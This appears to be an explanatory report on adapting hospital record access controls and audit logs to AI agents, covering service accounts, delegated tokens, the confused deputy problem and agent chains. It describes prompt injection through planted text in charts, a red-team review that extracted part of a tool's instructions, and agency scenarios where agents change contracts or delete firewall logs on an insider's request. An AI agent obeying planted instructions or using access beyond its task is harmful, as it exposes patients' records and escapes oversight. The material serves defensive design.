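# Hospital record access controls and audit logs as a model for AI agent permissions

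## How hospitals control access to patient records

A hospital keeps its patient records, orders and notes in an electronic health record (EHR) system. Thousands of people may use the system, and each of them needs some of the records but has no work-related reason to open most of the others. Hospitals therefore use access controls, which limit who may open a record, and audit logs, which show afterwards who did. They are now connecting the same system to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to look things up and carry out tasks. Like a member of staff, an agent has to see private information to do its work, but may be able to see or change far more than the work requires. The controls that hospitals have built for people are therefore a natural starting point for controlling agents.

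Before opening a record, the EHR checks the user's identity (authentication) and permissions (authorization). To authenticate, a nurse taps a badge or types a password, and the system matches it to an account. Authorization determines what that account may do, such as read a lab result, sign a note or order a drug. A thief with a stolen password can get past authentication. Authentication also can't prevent misuse by a legitimate user, such as a nurse who looks up her neighbor out of curiosity. Only a limit on what she may open, or someone reading the log later, will catch her.

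### Refusing beforehand or checking afterwards

A hospital's electronic health record (EHR) system can check each request for a record against a rule and block those that fail. Alternatively, it can allow and log the access so that the hospital can look for misuse later. Blocking prevents the harm if the rule is right. Later review can't undo a privacy violation, such as a nurse reading her neighbor's diagnosis, so it depends on staff knowing that their access may be reviewed and that misuse will have consequences.

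Hospitals use both access rules and audit logs, but they rely more on the logs. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), computer scientists at the University of Michigan who worked with the log of its health system, argue that exact rules are hard to write and harder to keep current because hospital staff move around. Residents and medical students change departments as often as once a week, so a list of who works where can be out of date within days. Care is also unpredictable. A doctor who runs to a collapsed patient on another ward needs to know about allergies at once, even though she wasn't scheduled to be there. Wrongly letting someone see a record takes away some of a patient's privacy, but wrongly keeping that doctor out may lead to the patient getting the wrong drug.

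A sensible access rule can block staff who need a record, as an example from the same paper shows. An imaginary patient, Alice, has an appointment with Dr. Dave. Her log for that day lists Dr. Dave, a nurse and a radiologist, and a surgeon appears in it some months later. All four had good reason to open the record. The nurse works with Dr. Dave, the radiologist read Alice's X-rays for him, and the surgeon operated on her after he referred her. A rule that admitted only people with an appointment would have shut out the nurse and the radiologist, even though there was no emergency. An administrator can add exceptions for colleagues and for imaging, but the exceptions multiply, and the EHR may not record the facts they depend on, such as which nurses work with which doctors.

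Hospitals therefore tend to grant access generously. Fabbri and LeFevre observe that far more people can typically open a given record than have a clinical or operational reason to. Their paper is fifteen years old and uses data from one institution, but rotating residents and emergency cover are still common in hospitals.

Broad access is safe only if someone reviews the log, and this review is the weak point. The Michigan system collected over 4 million log entries in a single week. One person reading an entry every second, day and night, would need 46 days to review them. According to the same paper, hospitals commonly investigated when a patient complained or monitored the records of famous people instead. Some staff were caught this way, and the paper mentions the hospital employees who looked into Britney Spears's record in 2008. These methods give little protection to a patient who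 is not famous and does not suspect anything.

Three tests narrow the access that staff would otherwise have:

- **Role:** the EHR checks whether the person's job, such as ward nurse or billing clerk, calls for this kind of information or action.
- **Treatment relationship:** the EHR looks for a recorded fact, such as an admission or a referral, that connects this member of staff to this patient's care.
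- **Purpose of use:** the hospital ties the access to a stated reason, such as treatment, billing or research.

The audit log supports the checks on role, treatment relationship and purpose by recording, in time order, who did what to which patient's record. In Michigan, each entry held a time, a user, a patient and a code for the action. A nurse who looks up her neighbor has the right role, but she is not treating the neighbor and her purpose is not treatment. A hospital that checks only her role will let her in. Hospitals that do refuse such requests usually let staff override the refusal by giving a reason, a procedure called break-the-glass.

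### AI agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out by calling software tools. A tool call is one request to another system, such as reading a lab result or placing an order. The model only produces text, so when it needs a lab result, it writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software passes the request to the EHR and returns the answer as text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. A hospital can therefore check each request before it reaches the EHR, and the check works the same way regardless of the reasoning that led to the request.

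The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (May 2026) gives healthcare organizations detailed advice on controlling AI agents. The Council is an American industry coalition that advises the government, and its cybersecurity group includes almost 500 organizations. The guide is voluntary and offers expert opinion on good practice, without tests of how well the practices work.

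The guide distinguishes how much human oversight an AI system has from what the system can do. A clinician can ignore bad advice from a program that only advises, but an agent with tools can read sensitive records, alter data and send messages before any human knows that something is wrong. For this reason, the Health Sector Coordinating Council believes a closely supervised system with tools may be more dangerous than a more independent one without them.

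The standard approach is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its work requires. The guide gives the example of an agent that drafts clinical notes, which should not hold credentials for submitting orders. Telling the agent in its instructions never to place an order is easier but less reliable, because a model can misread an instruction, and text hidden in a faxed letter or a patient's message can override it, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent's credentials do not cover orders, any order it tries to place will fail, even if the model has misread its instructions or they have been overridden.

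### What hospital agents do now

Much of the current work of AI agents in hospitals is reading and summarizing charts. Epic, a large American supplier of EHRs, sells a kit called Agent Factory that hospitals use to build their own agents. According to Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026), autonomous agents at Advocate Health prepare charts for the inpatient pharmacy and for infusions. ECU Health uses AI-written chart summaries in all nine of its hospitals so that case managers can follow a patient's whole stay at the daily discharge round, and one staff member says the tool saves about 20 hours of chart review a week. According to Pennic's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (2026), Oracle, a rival supplier, has launched an agent for hospital nurses that offers voice search, summaries and charting at the bedside.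 These are suppliers' accounts of their own products, and suppliers use the word "agent" loosely. Some products sold as agents may do little more than summarize text that other software has selected.

In October 2026, Epic released a feature that lets its agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). A hospital that has limited an agent inside the EHR now also has to ask what the same agent can do outside it.

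The most detailed recent figures on the adoption of AI agents come from a survey of 250 US health leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy, published in September 2026. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) reports that 28% said their organization already had agents in production, 44% said it was piloting or testing them, and another 21% said it expected to deploy them within a year. In the same survey, 72% said that AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval. Having a chief AI officer did not seem to help, since 73% of leaders at organizations with one reported the same thing.

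Imprivata, a security vendor, commissioned the survey, and the research firm Vanson Bourne carried it out. Imprivata sells identity management for hospital AI agents, so it gains when hospitals worry that they have lost track of theirs. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) makes clear that the 72% covers AI "tools" as well as agents, and includes organizations where unapproved deployment happens "at least occasionally", so a single unapproved transcription app could be enough for an organization to count. The same article gives the respondents' estimate that agents take part in 33% of clinical workflows, which is hard to reconcile with only 28% of organizations having any agents in production. Many respondents were probably guessing, or counted pilots and simpler software. The survey is decent evidence that agents are arriving in hospitals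 faster than the approval process can handle, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them access patient records.

*Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that only 17% of respondents thought their existing systems for identifying staff and granting them access would work for agents without changes. According to *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), the survey report urges hospitals to go beyond verifying who or what gets in and to define what an agent may do once inside. This applies the established distinction between authentication and authorization to software agents.

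Bettelheim also describes what an unapproved agent can do without any access to the EHR. In 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Even strict limits on who could open the seven records would have made no difference, because the assistant got the information from the conversation. Access controls protect the system they are built into, and a hospital can't apply them to an agent it doesn't know about.

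### An agent that drafts discharge summaries

An invented example illustrates how to scope and log an agent. A hospital with 400,000 patient records gives a full 30-bed ward an AI agent to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctors what happened in the hospital and what care should follow. When a patient is nearly ready to leave, a ward doctor asks the agent for a draft. The agent makes tool calls to the EHR to read the notes from that stay, the problem list, the medication list, the lab results and the imaging reports. It writes only an unsigned draft in that patient's record, which goes to nobody until the doctor corrects and signs it. The agent doesn't need to place orders, change the medication list or write to patients.

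*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's drafting tool at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. For 292 patients discharged in one week of April 2025, clinicians compared the doctor's summary with the tool's without knowing which was which. Overall scores were level, with a median of 14 out of 15 for each. The tool's summaries were more concise but less complete. Both reviewers said they would trust the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the tool's in 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the tool's summaries outright. The tool used GPT-4o, which is old by now, and a current model might well do better. Still, someone should check each summary before it reaches the patient's next doctor, because a tool that is usually right can occasionally leave out something important. In routine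 use, the hospital requires clinicians to review and edit every draft.

The invented agent chooses what to read, but the Groningen tool does not. Epic's software gathers the patient's notes and problem list and passes them to the model. Each summary runs in a separate process with one patient's data, and in the study the model could not reach any other system. Mehri and colleagues describe this separation as a way to keep one patient's details out of another's summary, but it also works as a very tight access control. The invented agent requests information one tool call at a time. This lets it follow up an odd lab result or open an older scan that a note refers to, but it can also request something it should not have, so another part of the system has to decide which requests succeed.

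On any given day, the agent needs to work in 30 of the hospital's 400,000 records. If the hospital let it use a doctor's login that opened every record, the agent could also read the other 399,970.

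## Comparing the agent's access pattern with that of staff

Before limiting which records the discharge-summary agent can open, the hospital should work out which ones the agent will normally open. Hospitals can tolerate broad access for staff partly because one person can misuse only a limited amount of it. A nurse reads one chart at a time, has other work to do and goes home at the end of the shift, so even if her login gives her access to 400,000 records, she will look at a few dozen. The EHR doesn't enforce these limits, and they don't apply to software.

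Agents and staff can be compared on ordinary measures from the audit log, such as how many patient records a user opens in a day and how quickly. Researchers have long used these logs to study doctors' workload, so there is good data on staff. The data on agents comes mainly from two university hospitals that built their own tools and from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

### Patients per day

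The best figures for ward doctors come from *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2019), which analyzed 15.9 million logged actions by 101 trainee doctors at Stanford between 2013 and 2016. On general medicine, a first-year trainee opened a median of 11 patients' records a day, and a more senior trainee opened 21. On the night team, the medians were 33 and 31, respectively. The data are old and from one hospital, but ward doctors probably still look after similar numbers of patients.

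Many other people open the same records. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, counted 3,303 workers who acted on the records of 382 newborn intensive care patients at Vanderbilt's medical center over four months. These workers were about 15% of the center's EHR users.

The number of records an agent opens depends on how the hospital sets it up. Stanford's ChatEHR gives a language model a patient's whole record. Staff can chat with it about one patient, or the hospital can run "automations", which apply fixed instructions to a group of patients on a schedule or after some event. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 people a day used the chat, with roughly three queries each, which is well within the human range. One automation, which looks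 for patients who could move to a less intensive unit, replaced the manual review of about 120 charts a day. Another screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for hospice care, which saves 18 to 20 hours a day according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. A reviewer who judged that automation's access by the standards used for doctors would have to investigate it constantly.

Duke's hospitals have a similar tool, Scout, which answers questions about a single patient and cites the source of each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao et al., 2026) reports that 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patients' records in 11 months. Most used it lightly, typically running about two tasks on the days they used it. But if Scout had accessed the EHR through one shared account that hid who was asking, the log would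 have shown a single user opening 37,002 patients' records.

### Share of the chart

Staff open a small part of what is available to them. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) studied 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic in Oregon. Doctors opened an average of 2.6% of the patient's available notes, and assistants opened 4.1%. At about half of the visits, the doctor opened no note from an earlier eye appointment. The 2.6% figure is too low to apply to a ward, because an eye doctor can ignore more of the chart than a ward doctor can, and the log doesn't record what doctors learn from summary screens. But doctors with harder cases are also selective. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians who reviewed complex cases opened an average of 8.3 notes each time.

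An agent can take in far more than staff can. A third of ChatEHR sessions used every type of data available, including notes, lab results, medication orders and records from other institutions. Scout searches in several steps and picks out what seems relevant, but at first its users could have it search a patient's entire history with one click. Duke removed that shortcut by July 2026, mainly because a task over the full history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for one limited to the last 30 days. Users can still search the whole history by typing in the dates. Removing the shortcut both saves money and helps protect patients' privacy, which may make this kind of limit easier for a hospital to adopt.

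Agents can also do worse work if they read too little of the record. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks based on real consultations between doctors. Each agent worked in a test EHR with one patient's record and had to find the relevant data, reach a decision, place any orders and write up the result. The tasks took an average of 27 tool calls. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks and made 41.9 calls per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29.3% with only 16.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 did better partly because it explored the record more deeply. But more calls do not guarantee a better answer, since Kimi-K2.6 made 42.4 and completed only 17%. Stronger models have come out since, so these success rates are probably too low for current agents. The call counts still indicate what a hospital might see in its log, and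 they suggest that a high count alone is a poor reason to suspect an agent.

### Speed

Lou, Lew and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians*, studied 3,239 clinicians at 14 hospitals in Missouri and Illinois. On a typical working day, a clinician generated 1,400 log entries in 295 minutes of EHR use, or about five a minute. Emergency doctors generated entries faster, at 9.9 a minute, in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, which covered 19 shifts.

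Scout took a median of 39.9 seconds to respond, and one task in ten took more than two and a half minutes. ChatEHR answered most queries in under 20 seconds, including the time to assemble the record. If an agent made PhysicianBench's average of 27 tool calls in 40 seconds, it would make about 40 a minute, eight times the rate of the clinicians Lou and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough because a doctor's click may open one tab, while one tool call may return a year of lab results.

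An agent's speed matters most when something goes wrong. At 21 patients a day, a doctor would need 52 years to open all 400,000 records in the invented hospital. An agent that spent 40 seconds on each would need about six months, and a hundred copies running at once would need less than two days. A weekly log review might catch a snooping doctor after a few dozen records, but the hundred copies could read every record before the review took place.

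### Working hours and order of steps

Doctors use the EHR at all hours. At Stanford, the night team's activity stopped at 7 a.m., but the day team's often continued past 9 p.m. Attipoe, Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours*, compared the logs of 56 pediatricians with their actual schedules. The pediatricians averaged 4.4 hours a day in the EHR during clinic hours and another 0.8 outside them, mostly in the evenings and on weekends. A doctor who opens a chart at 10 p.m. is therefore probably finishing her work. Whether an agent's activity at a given hour is unusual depends on its job. An agent that runs nightly screening should be active at night, whereas one that works only when a ward doctor asks should be active only after a request.

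The order of steps can also help to explain an access. Li and colleagues print a few rows from a log in which a worker saves a patient's bedside measurements, opens the list of past encounters 35 seconds later, and then moves through orders, history and medications over the next seven minutes. Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson (2026) argue in *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* that the clinical meaning of a row like this depends on the rows around it. In their example, an emergency doctor opens a scan of a patient's blood vessels at 7:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The alert makes it clear that the doctor opened the scan as part of the patient's care, which the row alone would not show.

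The records that staff read are also fairly predictable. In *Conceptualizing Machine Learning for Dynamic Information Retrieval of Electronic Health Record Notes*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a model on audit logs to predict which notes emergency clinicians would read while writing their own. Its AUC was 0.963, meaning it ranked a note the clinician read above an unread one about 96% of the time.

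A language model can take a different route each time it runs. Liu and colleagues ran every task three times, and GPT-5.5 solved 28% of the tasks in all three runs. That figure would have been 46% if the model had behaved identically on each run, and about 10% if success had been pure luck with equal odds on every task. The model was therefore consistent on some tasks and erratic on others.

Shorter tasks leave less room for variation. An earlier benchmark, *MedAgentBench* (2025), consists mostly of single steps, such as looking up one lab value or placing one order, and fails any agent that exceeds a fixed number of rounds. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports that the limit was eight rounds and that the original success rates ranged from 4% to about 70%. GPT-4.1 later reached 91%, and 98% with a memory component. A hospital can also cap the number of steps, which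 makes an agent's access pattern more predictable even when the model's choices vary.

### What triggers an access

A doctor opens a record because a patient arrives, a result comes back or a colleague calls, and occasionally just out of curiosity. An agent starts when a person asks it to, or when a schedule or event triggers it. After that, each request depends partly on the text it has just read, which is usually how the hospital wants it to work.

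Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the patient's record as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to prioritize their own instructions, but neither measure is completely reliable. Any text in the chart, including a note imported from another hospital, can therefore work as a command. A doctor who received a fax with instructions to open a stranger's record would ignore it or call security, but an agent that read the same instructions might open the record and copy its contents into a discharge summary.

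The person who wrote the text would not need a hospital login, only a way to get the text into the chart. A lot of outside text gets there legitimately, and more than half of ChatEHR sessions drew on records from other institutions. The resulting access would also look ordinary in the log, because the agent's usual account would be performing one of its usual actions.

Duke tested Scout's resistance to misuse in a security review between January and April 2026. The testers tried to get protected information out of Duke, move it from one patient to another and make the model produce harmful content. Yeh and colleagues report that the testers could not extract data across patients, and that Microsoft's security software detected attempts to override the model's restrictions. An unusual character substitution did reveal more of Scout's instructions than Duke had intended, and Duke fixed this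 before the wider launch.

The result is encouraging, but Yeh and colleagues don't give the number of attempts or describe a test with hostile text planted in a patient's record. Their review is therefore little evidence of how often such text would steer an agent. A hospital can measure this by planting harmless test instructions in the notes of fictional patients, in a copy of the EHR, and counting how often the agent makes a request that the task didn't call for.

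### One fault on every ward

Staff usually make mistakes one at a time. Lou and colleagues looked for orders that a clinician canceled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten, a common sign that the first order was for the wrong person. They found at least one on 295 of 75,546 working days (0.4%), and rarely more than one by the same clinician in a day.

An agent's mistakes can be correlated, meaning that they happen together because they share a cause. Suppose that 20 clinicians each make an error on 0.4% of days, independently. On a given day, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of them makes an error and practically no chance that all 20 do. Now suppose that 20 wards share an agent whose configuration is wrong on 0.4% of days. The average number of errors is the same, but they occur on all 20 wards at once, about one day in 250. The effect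 would probably be worse in practice, because a faulty configuration stays faulty until someone notices. The fault is also harder to spot by comparing wards, since they all look alike.

Duke found a fault of this kind while testing a discharge summary task in April 2026. The model sometimes misread doses that doctors had described in prose, and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could see the error. Duke caught it before the task went into clinical use, so no wrong dose reached a chart. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. They added this instruction first to that task and eventually to the general instructions that Scout follows for every user.

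A single change to the instructions thus protected everyone, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of staff, but a bad change would have spread just as widely. Hospitals that buy the same agent from one supplier could also share a fault, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council includes this kind of concentration risk in its guide.

Agents also make scattered errors. Shah and colleagues checked 719 ChatEHR summaries and found an average of 2.33 claims per summary that the record did not support, though half of the summaries had one or none. The discharge-summary agent will probably make both kinds of mistake. A doctor who reviews each draft has a reasonable chance of catching an isolated error, but she may miss a shared one that looks plausible and appears in every draft she has seen.

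### Where an agent is easier to supervise

An agent has no neighbors, former partners or favorite celebrities, so it lacks the usual motives for snooping. But a curious employee could ask the agent to open a record on her behalf, so the hospital has to monitor the requests as well as the agent. If the agent accepts only one kind of request, for patients on one ward, she has little opportunity to misuse it.

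Unusual access is also easier to spot when an agent has a narrow job. A ward doctor may have good reasons to read a ten-year-old letter or log in on a Sunday night. Stanford's automations use a fixed prompt and a fixed selection of data, so there are few innocent explanations for a request outside that selection. Exact rules are hard to write for doctors, but a hospital can write the rules for a narrow agent first and then build the agent to fit them.

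### A profile of the discharge-summary agent

The table below compares the hypothetical agent with a ward doctor. The figures are based on an assumed average stay of five days, so six of the ward's 30 patients go home each day. The agent drafts one summary for each of those six. The hospital should replace the invented figures with measurements from a trial.

| Measure | Ward doctor | Discharge-summary agent | Where the figures come from |
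|---|---|---|---|
| Patients opened per day | 11 for a first-year trainee, 21 for a senior one | 6 | Doctor: Wang and colleagues. Agent: invented. |
| Activity per day | 1,669 log entries for a first-year trainee, 2,008 for a senior one | 162 tool calls | Doctor: Wang and colleagues. Agent: six invented drafts at 27 calls each, the average in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. |
| Time reading each patient's chart | About 12 minutes a day for a first-year trainee, 7 for a senior one | 40 seconds per draft, including the writing | Doctor: Wang and colleagues. Agent: invented, based on Scout's median in Yeh and colleagues. |
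| Speed | About 5 log entries a minute | About 40 tool calls a minute | Doctor: calculated from Lou and colleagues. Agent: calculated from the two rows above. |
| Share of notes opened | 2.6% in an eye clinic, probably more on a ward | All notes from the current stay, and older ones if a note refers to them | Doctor: Chen and colleagues. Agent: invented. |
| Working hours | From 7 a.m., often past 9 p.m. | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Doctor: Wang and colleagues. Agent: invented. |
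| Order of steps | Varies with the patient and the doctor | Problem list, notes, medications, lab results, imaging, then any follow-up | Agent: invented. |
| Trigger | Patient care, and occasionally curiosity | A ward doctor's request, then the text of the record | No figures. |
| Typical error | A wrong-patient order on 0.4% of working days | One fault repeated in every draft until someone fixes it | Doctor: Lou and colleagues. Agent: no figure. |

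On these figures, the agent does much less in a day than the doctor, but in short, fast bursts. A limit based on a doctor's daily total would therefore be far too loose. Opening 33 records is ordinary for a doctor on a night shift, but if the agent opens that many on a day when six patients are going home, something has gone wrong, even if the EHR allowed every request.

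## Giving the agent an identity

A hospital can compare the agent's activity with this profile only if it can tell which log entries belong to the agent. The EHR also has to identify who or what is requesting access before it can check a role or a treatment relationship, and a hospital that finds misuse in the log has to know whom to question or which program to switch off.

US law already requires hospitals to give each user a unique name or number so that they can identify and track that user. The requirement comes from the 2003 security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on the privacy of health information. The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access, which leaves some doubt about whether an AI agent is a user or just a tool. The purpose of the requirement is clear either way, since a hospital can't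 tell which of two parties opened a record if they share an account.

An agent can be given access in three main ways: through a clinician's login, through a service account (an account for a program rather than a person), or through a delegated identity (a credential naming both the agent and the person it acts for). If a ward doctor asks for a discharge summary and the agent opens the patient's notes, the log entry will depend on which of these the agent uses.

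### Using a clinician's login

The easiest setup is to give the agent a clinician's login. The agent works inside the doctor's session or stores her password, and the EHR treats each tool call as if she had clicked a button. If the agent opens a patient's notes at 2:10 p.m., the log shows that the doctor opened them and contains no record of the agent.

An agent that uses a doctor's login can do everything the doctor can, including ordering drugs. The hospital also can't tell their actions apart. If text planted in a faxed letter leads the agent to open the record of a patient on another ward, the log will show that the doctor opened it, and she may struggle to prove otherwise. A doctor who was snooping could blame the agent. The volume of activity would rarely show which of them was responsible, because the agent's tool calls would add only about 10% to a first-year trainee's daily log entries.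 And if the agent misbehaves, the hospital can't lock it out without locking out the doctor too.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide rules out this arrangement. It forbids AI systems from working under shared human accounts and requires the audit trail to attribute each action to both the AI system and the human who authorized its operation. The guide uses "must" for both, which marks them as baseline requirements.

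### Giving the agent a service account

With a service account, the hospital registers the agent, issues it a key and gives it its own permissions. The log shows that the discharge-summary agent opened the notes at 2:10 p.m. The hospital can deny the agent the right to order drugs, count the records it opens and disable it without affecting anyone else.

But the log doesn't show who asked. If a curious employee gets the agent to summarize her neighbor's stay, the entry looks like any other. The agent's own software may record the requests, and a reviewer could match them to the EHR's log by time, but the matches become unreliable when two doctors ask at once. A service account also needs enough access to serve everyone who might use the agent, so a person with little access can get more by asking the agent.

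Service accounts are still the natural choice for work that nobody requests at the time, such as Stanford's scheduled screening. For such work, the person to record is whoever approved the job and is responsible for it.

### Delegating from the doctor to the agent

A delegated identity puts both names in the log: the discharge-summary agent opened the notes at 2:10 p.m. on behalf of the ward doctor. A typical setup works as follows:

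1. The doctor signs in to the EHR with her badge and asks for a summary.
2. The agent sends proof of her session, along with its own key, to a server that issues credentials.
3. The server checks both and returns a token. This is a short piece of digitally signed data that states who the user is, which agent is acting, what the agent may do and when the token expires, for example in ten minutes.
4. The agent attaches the token to every tool call.
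5. The EHR checks the signature and the expiry time, decides whether to allow the call, and logs both names.

The usual technology for this is OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a user in another without learning the user's password. An extension called Token Exchange, published in 2020, includes a field for the acting party, but the EHR has to use it. If the EHR reads only the doctor's name, the hospital can't tell the agent's actions from the doctor's, as with a shared login.

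In step 5, the safe rule is to allow only actions that both the user and the agent may take. If U is the set of actions open to the user and A is the set open to the agent, the agent's effective permissions are U ∩ A. Neither can gain access through the other. The table applies the rule to the ward doctor and to a ward clerk, who books appointments but may not read clinical notes.

| Action | Agent's own permission | Doctor's | Clerk's | Agent acting for the doctor | Agent acting for the clerk |
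|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notes from this stay | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Write an unsigned draft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sign the summary | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order a drug | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Book a follow-up appointment | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the doctor tells the agent to prescribe an antibiotic, the EHR rejects the call because the agent isn't permitted to order drugs. She can still place the order herself. If the agent had been using her login, the order would have gone through, even if the instruction had come from planted text.

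The intersection narrows access only if the doctor's permissions or the agent's own are limited. If the doctor may open all 400,000 records and the hospital has set no limit on the agent's patients, the agent acting for her may open all 400,000 too. Delegation makes it possible to limit the agent's patients, but the hospital still has to set that limit.

Delegation also has weaknesses. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief can use it until it expires. At the agent's pace of 40 tool calls a minute, the thief could make about 400 calls with a ten-minute token, whereas a permanent key would keep working until someone noticed the theft. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, finalized guidelines in September to help organizations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. A reviewer may also wrongly assume that the doctor approved every request logged under her name. Her name shows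 that she started the task, but the agent chose the individual requests, and she may not have known about or wanted some of them.

Agencies have not yet settled the details. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plans for a project on the subject and lists OAuth among the standards the project might use. NIST asked the public how to handle "on behalf of" delegation, how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, and whether that identity should be permanent or last for a single task. The paper received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and in November NIST was still planning the demonstration. Hospitals don't need to wait for it, since much of the problem is familiar. A NIST post drawing on those responses describes many of the difficulties with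 agents as the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades.

Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, reports that 35% of the organizations in the Imprivata survey run agents under "delegated clinical identity", 16% use only service accounts and 46% use both. "Delegated clinical identity" could cover anything from a token that identifies both the agent and the doctor to a doctor's stored password, so the survey doesn't show how many hospitals could tell an agent's actions from a doctor's.

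### The confused deputy

If the agent has a service account, the clerk in the table can ask it to summarize a patient's stay, and the EHR will allow the request because the agent may read notes. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act for them. Norm Hardy, a programmer, named it in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a protected folder where the system kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

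The compiler could not determine whose authority it was using. The intersection rule fixes this problem in the clerk's case, because the EHR checks his permissions as well as the agent's.

The most detailed official account of how this affects AI agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on May 1. In one of its invented scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The company is slow to notice because the audit log shows a trusted agent performing every action, which looks legitimate.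 In another scenario, an insider without administrator rights asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

Prompt injection is a harder case. When a planted instruction in a faxed letter steers the discharge-summary agent, the party with few privileges is the letter's writer. The token names the doctor and the agent, so the EHR checks their permissions and not the writer's. If the doctor and the agent may both open the record the writer wants, the request succeeds. Booth and colleagues suggest tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that a system can consider this before allowing an action. This would be useful but difficult, because a model that has read a letter and 50 notes doesn't reliably indicate which of them led to a particular request. For now, narrow permissions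 are the better protection.

### Chains of agents

A hospital may also let agents call each other. Suppose the discharge-summary agent can call a pharmacy agent to check a patient's drugs, and the pharmacy agent has permission to change the medication list. If the pharmacy agent acts on its own permissions whenever a trusted agent calls it, the discharge-summary agent can change medication lists through it, although the hospital deliberately withheld that right. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns about this kind of escalation, giving the example of a documentation agent that gets an administrative agent to modify system settings. It also wants hospitals to guard against compromised agents that pass malicious instructions to others.

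The intersection rule also applies to chains of agents. If B is the set of actions open to the pharmacy agent, the chain may do only what is in U ∩ A ∩ B, so the medication list stays unchanged. Each link needs a new token that keeps the doctor's name. Token Exchange can record the earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard this record is only informational, and access depends on the user, the current agent and the token's stated limits. The hospital therefore has to narrow those limits at each handoff to enforce the rule along the whole chain.

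A strict intersection of two agents' permissions can be too narrow. The pharmacy agent may need dispensing records that the discharge-summary agent can't read, and the hospital might still want the pharmacy agent to answer a simple question from the other agent, such as whether two drugs interact. The hospital can make an exception for that one question and fix the form of the answer. This is safer than letting one agent use all of another's access, but each exception creates another opportunity for a confused-deputy problem.

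The six agencies recommend that organizations authenticate every call between agents. They also recommend that an agent pass on its authority only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. They want a central system to check permission at each request. An agent that checks only at startup may keep acting on an approval that no longer applies.

### Issuing credentials

The agencies advise giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with unique keys or certificates, and keeping a registry of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the registry, and the organization should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. Agents should not share a key, because anyone who stole it could impersonate any of them.

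A registry would address part of the problem of unapproved agents. Brinsa reports that in the Imprivata survey, where respondents could choose several answers, 71% said that IT sets up agents' access, 47% mentioned approved self-service, and 37% admitted to ad hoc or unapproved deployment. If the EHR refuses unregistered agents, a department can't simply connect one, but it can still give the agent a doctor's password, which is another reason to forbid shared logins.

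The agencies' guidance is expert opinion illustrated with invented scenarios. It tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out the discharge-summary agent, since few kinds of data are more sensitive than medical records. Hospitals already go beyond that limit, which gives them more reason to follow the advice on identity.

### The Ontario note-taker

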